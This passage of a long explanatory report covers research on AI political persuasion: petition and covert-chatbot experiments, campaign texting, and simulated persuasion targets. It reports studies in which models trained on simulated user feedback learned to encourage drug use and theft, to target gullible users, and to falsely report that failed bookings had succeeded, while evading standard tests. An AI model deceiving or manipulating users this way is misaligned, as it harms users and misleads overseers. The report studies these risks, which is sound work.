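To find out what that might be, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction was unusually likely to suggest practical action, such as contacting a politician, and this strategy was the one most strongly associated with opinion change. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with it. Responding directly to what the person had said was among the strategies associated with larger shifts, while rebutting the person was associated with smaller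 ones.

This is weak evidence for adaptation because a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. The researchers don't treat the associations as causal. GPT-5's appeals to credibility in the PersuasionTrace experiments are weak evidence for the same reason.

Both experiments support the broader claim that recent models are highly persuasive. In August, chatbots moved 20.3 per cent of people on immigration, while a human advocate's video moved 13.5 per cent. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so the difference in format may explain as much of the gap as the models do.

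### Why the results don't form a trend line

Plotting all these effects by release date would not reliably show how fast persuasion is improving, because the experiments differed in design. Grok 4 was the only model in both of the benchmark's experiments, and its effect on views about immigration was 18.8 in August and 12.0 in November. The drop is more likely due to a difference in the November experiment, where models tried to move people in both directions and always against their existing views, than to Grok 4 losing a third of its persuasive power in three months.

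Comparing the benchmark with Hackenburg and colleagues' results is harder than comparing those two experiments, which shared a team, a country and an outcome measure. A change in the share of people on one side can't be converted into an average shift on a 0 to 100 scale, because the number who switch sides depends on how close to the midpoint people started. A small average shift among people near the midpoint can move more of them across it than a larger shift among people with firm views.

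Even results on the same scale can be hard to compare. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with expert humans, models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had an average effect of about 13 or 14 points, compared with 10.6 points for the information instruction in the 2025 experiments. Better models might explain the difference of around 3 points, but so might the choice of issues and the length of the conversations. The debaters in the contests chose issues they expected to argue persuasively, and those conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in the earlier experiments.

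The best remedy is to include the same older model in every new experiment and compare the others with it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points in their three experiments. That consistency makes it much more believable that the models that beat GPT-4o in the third experiment really were more persuasive. An open model would be even better in the long term, because its developer can't alter or withdraw copies researchers have already downloaded.

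Earlier work found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones when they wrote a single message, but among the ten open models, persuasiveness in conversation kept increasing with size. Larger models may respond better to what people say, or they may have more to tell them over several turns. Researchers could test this by adding a yoked control for each model in such a series. If the difference in persuasion between the conversation and yoked groups grew with model size, better adaptation would be the likelier explanation.

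## Evidence from real actions and everyday chatbot use

Most of the effects described so far are changes in survey ratings, given by people who had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a political issue. The donation contest between Claude and the canvassers involved real money, but its participants had also signed up to talk. The council in the school street example would face a harder task, because it needs parents to respond to its consultation and most of them will never open a chat window to discuss the plan.

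### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation could get people to sign a real petition. They ran two experiments with British adults, one with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, voting reform and child poverty. Most people talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth formed an active control group. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

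Everyone could then sign by going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus. When they could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. The chat had much less effect on an effortful task, in which people could click up to 100 times to earn more for the organisation. It added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

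Signing a petition takes little effort, so these results don't show that a chatbot could change how someone votes. The experiments also had no group that read a static message, so a leaflet that ended by asking people to sign might have produced part of the increase.

The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible.

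The results about information are more convincing. Across conditions in the first experiment, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change and −0.15 with signing. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. In that experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The amount of information, which predicts attitude change well in other experiments, therefore may not explain why people act.

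This may be partly because the two effects occur in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A parent who already rates the school street plan at 90 out of 100 can barely move up the scale and doesn't need more facts about traffic, but she may never have got round to telling the council she supports it. If a conversation prompted her to write to the council, an experiment that measured only her rating would miss that effect.

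### Choosing tactics during the conversation

The second petition experiment compared seven single strategies with one that combined them. In one of the seven, the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and in another it led them through increasingly specific commitments. In the combined version, the model had descriptions of all seven and chose which to use as the conversation went on.

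The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for planning and 20.6 for escalating commitments. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error for comparing two strategies is around 4 points, so the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over planning could be due to chance. But a persuader doesn't know in advance which strategy will work best, so it also makes sense to compare the combined strategy with the average of the seven single ones. That average was about 19 points, and the combined strategy beat it by 4 to 5 points, which is probably a real difference.

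Adaptation may not explain this result. A model told to use only one tactic could still read and answer every reply. People who met several tactics may have been more likely to sign just because one of them happened to work. The researchers could check this by adding a group in which software picks from the same seven tactics at random before each message. If the model's own choices gained more signatures than random ones, it would be using the replies to choose well.

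### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in the petition experiments didn't know what the model wanted, but the petition's cause was still the subject of the whole conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a situation much closer to everyday use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

| Group | Chatbot for eight weeks | Afterwards |
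|---|---|---|
| Covert | Custom-built, argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | No overt conversation |
| Unmodified | Ordinary | No overt conversation |
| Overt | Ordinary | One openly persuasive conversation |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Chatbots can't force users into overtly persuasive conversations, so Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

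The covert effect may well be zero. If the groups were equal in size and people's initial attitudes predicted half of the variation in their final ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09. The top of that range is a quarter of the overt effect.

The reason for the difference is less clear. The topic may simply not have come up very often. People ask chatbots for help with emails, code and recipes, and many could go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. The average across the whole covert group is

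average effect = share of people with whom the topic arose × effect on those people

If the topic came up with everyone, the covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the overt conversation. If it came up with only 9.4 per cent of people, the covert arguments were as effective for those people as the overt conversation, because an effect of 0.36 in 9.4 per cent of people averages out to the same 0.034 across everyone.

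When the topic did come up, the argument may have been only a sentence or two in an answer about something else. Suppose the policy were a higher minimum wage and someone asked for help with a café's staffing budget. A chatbot could mention how wages affect jobs, but most of its answer would have to be about the budget. The person would then have far less to think about than in a conversation devoted to the policy. The effect of an early remark could also have faded by the end of the eight weeks, whereas the overt conversation took place afterward.

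The instructions might also have been too weak. A model instructed to hide its aim may leave out its best evidence or raise the subject too tentatively. In other experiments, different instructions changed persuasive effects by several points. Alternatively, covert persuasion itself may be limited, because someone who wants a budget finished isn't weighing up a policy and may ignore the argument however well the model makes it.

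Secrecy itself is an unlikely explanation, since hiding the aim should help the persuader if it has any effect. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure reduced persuasion, but its disclosure was more explicit. A card shown before the chat stated the chatbot's intent and reproduced its instructions word for word. That experiment also used 60 British policy positions chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them, which left more persuasion for the card to reduce.

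The conversation logs could show whether the topic just came up too rarely. As long as the covert chatbot behaves normally until someone mentions the policy, the version of the chatbot that a person receives can't affect whether they mention it for the first time. Researchers could therefore compare the people in the covert group who mentioned it with the people in the unmodified group who also did. A large difference between them would mean that covert arguments work on those who meet them. If the difference were small, a further experiment could ask everyone to discuss the policy with a chatbot that hides its aim, and vary its instructions. (Any experiment like this raises questions about consent.)

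### Reach multiplied by effect

The same arithmetic applies to a whole electorate:

population effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot measure only the second factor. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people, comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos of human persuaders. In the first, both the chatbot and the video raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. (Newer models did better than a similar video in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.)

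Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. With 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation has the lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per person persuaded is

3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific reduced it to $48. For video, the researchers assumed 5 cents per view and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, which gives $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

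This comparison favours chatbots because it discounts only the video. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's experimental effect would survive when it ran as an advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure for video but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect:

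| Share of experimental effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded, video | Cost per person persuaded, chatbot through unpaid Meta ads |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% | $100 | $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 14% | $7 | $526 |

The last row probably discounts chatbots too heavily, since someone who chooses to type a reply is more attentive than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But the transcripts suggest that some discount is needed. Chen and colleagues compared the chats and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta.

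Getting people to reply is a bigger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, or about 0.9 per cent, typed two or more messages. If the effect on each of them was 5 percentage points, the average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.009 × 5, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 people. The researchers describe these as votes, although their experiments measured support for policies. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people who reply would double the total. Simon argues more generally that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

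### Phone calls and campaign texts

A persuader can try to reach more people by contacting them directly. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ethan Busby and colleagues used an AI to phone roughly 4,300 American adults and discuss government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the team recruited participants through a survey company in May and June 2025. Participants answered three questions on each issue before the call.

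Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment with AI calls that lasted two or three minutes. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The AI asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, people moved towards the AI's position, and moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

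The comparison of voices fits the earlier finding that a human-like manner makes little difference. The calls also show that AI can persuade people in a short spoken conversation. They don't show how people would respond to an unexpected call, because the participants had joined a study and knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters unsolicited texts from chatbots loaded with approved material. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A company called Convos starts such conversations with mass texts, and Deseret News (2026) reported that voters can text the number back at any time. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* described how the bots also record what each voter wants. Campaigns use this information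 to shape later messages, so they can adapt between conversations as well as during them.

Response rates are low. To support the candidate Chris Taylor, the group Defend Our Courts used a Convos assistant to text more than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 replied. That is 0.9 per cent, almost the same as for the $1 advertisement. If every reply led to a conversation with an effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would have gained about 500 supporters, or 0.05 per cent of those it texted.

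These figures don't include any loss of support among the other 99 per cent. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reported that many voters already find political texts annoying and overwhelming. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and Britain judged political outreach more negatively when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. If annoyance at the Wisconsin texts lowered the candidate's support by even 0.05 points among the people who didn't reply, it would have cancelled out the gain.

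Hiding that the texter is an AI might not help a campaign. A person behind the startup in the *Campaigns & Elections* article said that some voters reply more readily when they know they are texting with an AI. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that introduced itself as human was exactly as persuasive, on average, as one that said it was an AI. Disclosing that the texter is an AI may therefore hurt a campaign less than disclosing the AI's instructions.

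Campaigns could measure the effect of their texts quite easily by leaving out a random group of voters and surveying both groups later.

### Why persuasion is hard to see in the real world

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success in experiments doesn't carry over to real life. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used AI texts got replies from 1.7 per cent of voters, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Foreign propaganda seems to have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above level 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

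Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and tend to trust the AI. The response rates and Kalla's experiment support the point about attention.

The election results are much weaker evidence. Most of the money went on advertisements, which are static messages, so the results reveal little about conversation. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and the text campaigns were far too small to show up in the results. By the estimate above, the Wisconsin texts would have moved the people who received them by about 0.05 points. So few people replied that we would expect the same result even if AI conversations were extremely persuasive.

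The evidence from propaganda has a different weakness, because OpenAI can report only the operations it finds. An operation that quietly persuades people may be harder to notice than one that copies its own posts and replies to itself, so the known cases could be less effective than average. This doesn't show that successful operations exist, but the reported failures can't rule them out.

The most serious possibility is that whoever controls a popular chatbot could have it argue covertly, as Kalla's did, with users who are already paying attention and don't need to be persuaded to answer a text. The effect in that experiment was equivalent to 1 percentage point across everyone who used the covert chatbot, including people with whom the topic may never have come up. Overt conversations with a 21-point effect would need to reach about 5 per cent of the same people to match it, and the campaign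 texts and advertisements reached about 1 or 2 per cent. If the covert effect is real at all, it could therefore matter more in an election than a much larger overt one.

Nobody would notice a 1-point shift in polls that are off by four points. Investigators would have a better chance if they tested the chatbot directly. They could pose as users with opposite views, ask it about the same policy many times, and check whether it always argued against the user's view.

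## Simulated people as targets

Almost every result so far came from tests on people, who are expensive to recruit and can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using a simulated target, usually a language model instructed to play the person being persuaded. The council in the school street example could have a model play the mother at the gate and test fifty versions of its argument on that model in an afternoon.

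Moore and colleagues paid each participant in their text conversations $2.50. At that rate, the 7,290 simulated conversations they ran to compare six persuaders would have cost about $18,000 with people. Simulated targets also make experiments repeatable, because every persuader can face a target with the same starting opinion. And researchers can use them for dialogues too harmful to run on people, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to take drugs. But these advantages only help if simulated targets respond to persuasion roughly as people do.

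### One model persuading another

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had language models try to persuade each other. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The target gives its opinion of a claim, with a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support).
2. The persuader argues for the claim, whatever its own view.
3. The target replies and gives a new score. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the persuader has sent four messages or the target reaches 5.
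4. A final prompt reminds the target of the claim and asks for its opinion and score once more.

The researchers count every message as a turn, so they call this a nine-turn conversation. They also ran a short version in which the persuader sends one message. If s₀ is the target's first score and s₁ its last, the result is

change = (s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) if the score rises, or (s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) if it falls

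This puts every result between −1 and 1, but it makes the results depend partly on where targets start. A target that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, while one that goes from 2 to 4 scores 0.67.

The claims included 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both did about 30 per cent better than Claude 3 Haiku. Four messages were more persuasive than one, though the first two usually had the most effect. Human belief traces also show early movement. How easily a model was persuaded depended on the subject. GPT-4o resisted false claims much better than Llama-3.3-70B, but was easier to persuade on matters of opinion.

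To check the scores, twelve graduate students read 125 of the conversations and judged from the target's messages whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the target's own score 76 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63. The ranking of three Claude models as persuaders also matched the one Anthropic had found with human readers in 2024, although a random ranking of three models would match one time in six.

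The students' judgments show that a target's score usually fits what it wrote, but they don't show that a person would have changed their mind at the same point. In one exception, a Llama-3.3-70B target gave full support to the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach, but its reason was that the claim could be a useful teaching aid if presented as a humorous exaggeration, which is a different claim.

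In another test, the researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of arguments from Anthropic's experiment and asked which was more persuasive. It picked the argument that had persuaded people more only 54.6 per cent of the time. Bozdag and colleagues treat this as a reason to simulate conversations instead of asking a model to judge arguments. But if a model can barely tell which arguments persuade people, it may not respond to arguments as a person would when it simulates one.

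### How easily models give up correct answers

Some researchers study how persuadable models themselves are, because a user might talk a medical chatbot out of a correct answer. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine models with a procedure called DuET-PD. They asked each model multiple-choice questions, then sent it three messages arguing for a particular wrong answer if it had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it had answered wrongly. They repeated the question after each message. They had prepared all the messages in advance, so the persuasion was open-loop.

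On questions about professional knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent to 27.3 per cent after three misleading messages, as it abandoned about half of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97 per cent of its correct answers.

The quality of the argument often made little difference. In one version, the messages repeated that the wrong answer was correct, without giving a reason. Across seven smaller open models, this overturned 76 per cent of correct answers, compared with 74 per cent for messages that cited evidence. Evidence did help with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, raising the average share of correct answers overturned from 32 to 41 per cent.

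A developer wants a model to hold on to correct answers, whereas an evaluator wants a simulated target to give them up about as often as people do, so improving a model for one purpose can make it worse for the other. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist misleading messages and accept valid corrections, which raised its accuracy on safety questions after misleading messages from 4 to 77 per cent. This made the model a more reliable assistant without necessarily making it a more realistic simulation of a person. The repetition result is a more direct problem for simulation, because if a target gives in to bare assertion, an evaluator can't use it to distinguish skilled persuasion from repetition.

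### Comparing models with Reddit users

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' changes of mind with those of real people. The researchers used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but the poster had marked only one. Eight models then played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

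The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They were right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because exactly half the replies had succeeded. They agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so combining several models probably wouldn't fix the problem.

The models also differed in how often they accepted the replies. The reported error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent and GLM-4.7 about a third. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer, and Gemini's rate fell to about 20 per cent. An evaluator using Gemini as the target could therefore make the same arguments look about four times as persuasive by rewording its instructions.

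People and models responded to some of the same features, such as longer replies and links to sources. But replies that introduced new content worked better on people, while replies that used much the same words as the original post worked better on models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42 per cent of people but 24 per cent of models on average. Such replies made up 1 per cent of the total, so the comparison is imprecise.

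The low agreement may partly reflect how unpredictable individuals are. The models knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts. The study didn't test human readers on the same predictions, and they might also have done only slightly better than chance. Some replies counted as failures may have changed the poster's mind later in the discussion. An evaluator mainly needs to know a persuader's average effect, which a simulator could estimate correctly while misjudging individuals. But acceptance rates for the same replies ranged from a third to 80 per cent, which suggests that averages are unreliable too.

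### When a different target reverses the ranking

A target can be too demanding as well as too easy to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The persuader knows nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. Revealing two particular facts wins the target over, but revealing all of them leads it to choose a different proposal. In the harder version, the persuader has to learn what the target knows and values through conversation.

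The simulated target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric. Human persuaders won 29 per cent of their games against it, while OpenAI's o3 won 6 per cent. The humans' lead disappeared when people took the program's place. When these people acted on values the researchers assigned to them, o3 won 51 per cent of its games and human persuaders won 34 per cent. When they acted on their own values, o3 won 43 per cent and human persuaders won 37 per cent. Neither of o3's leads was statistically significant.

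o3 persuaded people more easily than the program, partly because people said what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, people also sometimes chose the persuader's, whereas the program always kept its first choice. When people acted on values assigned to them, o3 asked what they knew or valued 0.4 times per game and revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 times and revealed 1.9 facts. So o3 could persuade people by giving them a lot of information without first finding out what they needed to hear.

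This fits the idea that information can substitute for adaptation, but one result is evidence against it. Among people acting on their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43 to 94 per cent when it could see their answers to survey questions about the issue. This form of profile-based personalisation had a far larger benefit than Hackenburg and colleagues found. However, the result comes from only 41 games, and the difference was not significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

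### A simulated target with linked beliefs

In the PersuasionTrace project, Moore and colleagues built a target whose beliefs follow explicit rules. They used a Bayesian network, which represents beliefs as probabilities and specifies how each one affects the others. For each of 27 propositions, a language model, rather than a survey of people, supplied four related beliefs and the links between them. Another model estimated how likely an American adult would be to hold each combination.

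The target processes each message in three stages:

1. GPT-5.4-mini splits the message into at most five claims. It scores each for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of logic, emotion and credibility.
2. Fixed equations update the beliefs.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

For each claim and each belief it bears on, the equations are

f = (φ / 3) × r

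u = 2(p − 0.5)

LR = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1 / (1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

Here r is the claim's relevance to the belief and p is how strongly the claim supports the persuader's goal, both from 0 to 1. The strength of the claim's rhetoric, φ, depends on how susceptible this target is to logic, emotion and credibility. The simulator multiplies the odds of the belief by the likelihood ratio, LR.

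Suppose the persuader supports the proposition that social media are making people stupid. The target gives a probability of 0.5 to the linked belief that scrolling through feeds shortens attention spans. The proposition has a probability of 0.66 if that belief is true and 0.34 if it is false, so it starts at 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.50. The persuader then cites a study on short videos and attention, for which p = 0.9, r = 0.8 and φ = 0.9:

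f = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

u = 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8

LR = 1 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 1.192

The odds of the linked belief rise from 1 to 1.192, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 1.192 / 2.192 = 0.544. The probability of the proposition then rises from 0.5 to 0.544 × 0.66 + 0.456 × 0.34 = 0.514, so this claim moves the target 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

These equations limit what the simulator can show about adaptation. Each relevant claim adds another push, so a persuader who makes more claims will usually do better. A claim's effect also depends on its relevance to the network's beliefs, not on whether it answers what the target has just said. Yoked messages would therefore probably work almost as well on this target as messages written for it, whether or not that is true of people. A persuader could still benefit from noticing that a target responds to evidence and not to emotion.

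### Checking the simulator

The researchers compared the Bayesian target with two prompted models. Both received the proposition and a starting opinion, and one also received the list of linked beliefs. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 1, except for human-likeness and rank:

| Check | Bayesian target | Prompted model | Prompted model with linked beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 (people scored 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
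| Extra movement when the persuader only restates its claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Rank of the restating persuader, out of six | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Error in reproducing real people's beliefs | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |

The restating persuader sent the same sentence every turn, saying only that the proposition was true or that it was false. Both prompted models' beliefs moved further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. For example, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved a prompted model's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while the restating persuader moved it from 0.027 to 0.92.

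To measure bias, the researchers paired conversations for and against the same proposition, with mirror-image starting beliefs. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, GPT-5 moved the belief of the prompted model with linked beliefs from 0.01 to 0.93 when arguing in favour, but the target's belief stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against.

Such flaws can greatly change how persuaders rank. The restating persuader competed with five of the strongest models available (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). It came first against one prompted target and second against the other, but last against the Bayesian target. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse against the Bayesian target than against the prompted ones.

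This is good evidence against using these prompted models as targets, since it's hard to believe that repeating one sentence would persuade people better than a strong model's arguments. The evidence that the Bayesian target behaves like a person is weaker. The researchers didn't test the restating persuader on people, so they don't know how much it would move them. The target resists restatement largely by design, because they told GPT-5.4-mini not to count bare assertion as logic, which leaves such a message with little rhetorical force. Its low bias is also largely by design, because the update equations treat both directions alike. Real people may find some propositions easier to accept than to reject, so the least biased target isn't necessarily the one most like a person.

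The human-likeness scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind. It gave the Bayesian target a slightly higher score than real people, which could mean that the simulation is excellent or that the judge can't recognise people well. A better test would show the judge one human and one simulated target and count how often it identifies the human.

For the last check, the researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real people and compared its results with what those people came to believe. The best and worst simulators differed by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and all the data came from 84 people discussing one proposition. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal. A simulator can also have low error while showing none of the variety of real people. If people's final opinions follow a bell curve, a simulator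 that always gives the mean will be, on average, about 30 per cent closer to a randomly chosen person than another randomly chosen person would be.

The Bayesian target also seems unable to reproduce a common pattern in people, many of whom shifted a lot early and then drifted partway back. The simulator changes a target's beliefs only in response to the persuader's claims, so the target can't drift back unless the software counts one of those claims as supporting the other side.

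### Training a persuader on simulated people

A simulator's flaws matter more when developers use it for training, because training rewards whatever works on the simulator. A persuader trained against the prompted targets above could earn high rewards by restating its claim. Hackenburg and colleagues largely avoided this risk by training and testing their reward model with real people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. It also learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings.

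The model also learned to target susceptible users. When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from background information that portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers had written these clues in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model could find susceptible people among real users. An average can still hide the problem, because only about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen test conversations would involve susceptible users.

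Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. The researchers also tried using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

Later studies examined whether the gains from such training carry over to other targets. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained against one simulated target became more persuasive against two others, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper presents this as evidence that the model hadn't just learned to exploit the target it trained on. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar transfer for a persuader trained on a hidden measurement of the target's belief after each turn.

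Success that carries over to another model is weaker evidence than success that carries over to people, because models share weaknesses. Tan and colleagues used repetition to sway models including versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Chen, Chen and Li found that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Rewarding the persuader after every turn could also make the simulator easier to exploit, since the persuader gets frequent feedback on which messages work.

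In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, and tested one of the models on people. Simulated shoppers chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's 55.9 per cent of the time. Real people did so in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, so the gain carried over almost exactly. The pitches were single messages, and people only said which one would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show that skill at adapting to replies would also carry over.

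The training had side effects, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The share of the Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for the other model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama.

### How an evaluator could validate a simulated target

Moore and colleagues' checks suggest a more demanding test, in which the simulator has to predict results from people that its designers haven't seen:

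1. Run conversations with people on at least ten harmless issues. Use persuaders that should differ in strength, such as a strong model, a weak one and one that only restates its claim, and include an active control and a yoked control.
2. Use half the issues to build and adjust the simulator, then stop changing it.
3. On the remaining issues, give the simulated targets the same starting opinions as the people and run the same persuaders.
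4. Compare each persuader's average effect, the ranking of persuaders, the spread of individual changes and the gap between the live and yoked conversations. The simulator should also predict better than a simple rule that gives every persuader the same effect.
5. Decide before seeing the results how large an error is acceptable.

With 300 people in each of the five groups, participant payments would total about $3,750 at Moore and colleagues' rate. Under the same assumptions as the earlier yoked control calculation, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 3 points. That would probably be enough to tell whether a strong model beats the restating persuader. Measuring a small benefit from adaptation would still take thousands of people per group, so a validation study of this size can't show that a simulator estimates that benefit accurately.

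Anyone who trains a persuader against the simulator needs to test it on people again, because the trained persuader may exploit flaws in the simulator that the original persuaders never triggered. Suppose the persuader's effect on simulated targets rises from 8 to 14 points, while its effect on people rises from 8 to 9. Five of the six points it gained would be specific to the simulator, and further training would probably widen the gap.

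Evaluators can't ethically run the same checks for the most harmful dialogues, and a simulator that accurately predicts views on a harmless issue, such as a school street, could be badly wrong about someone in distress. Evaluators can still use simulated versions of these dialogues to see what a persuader attempts, for example whether it lies or encourages self-harm, but they shouldn't use the simulated target's change of mind to estimate how many people would be persuaded.

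## Tests run by AI developers and the rules behind them
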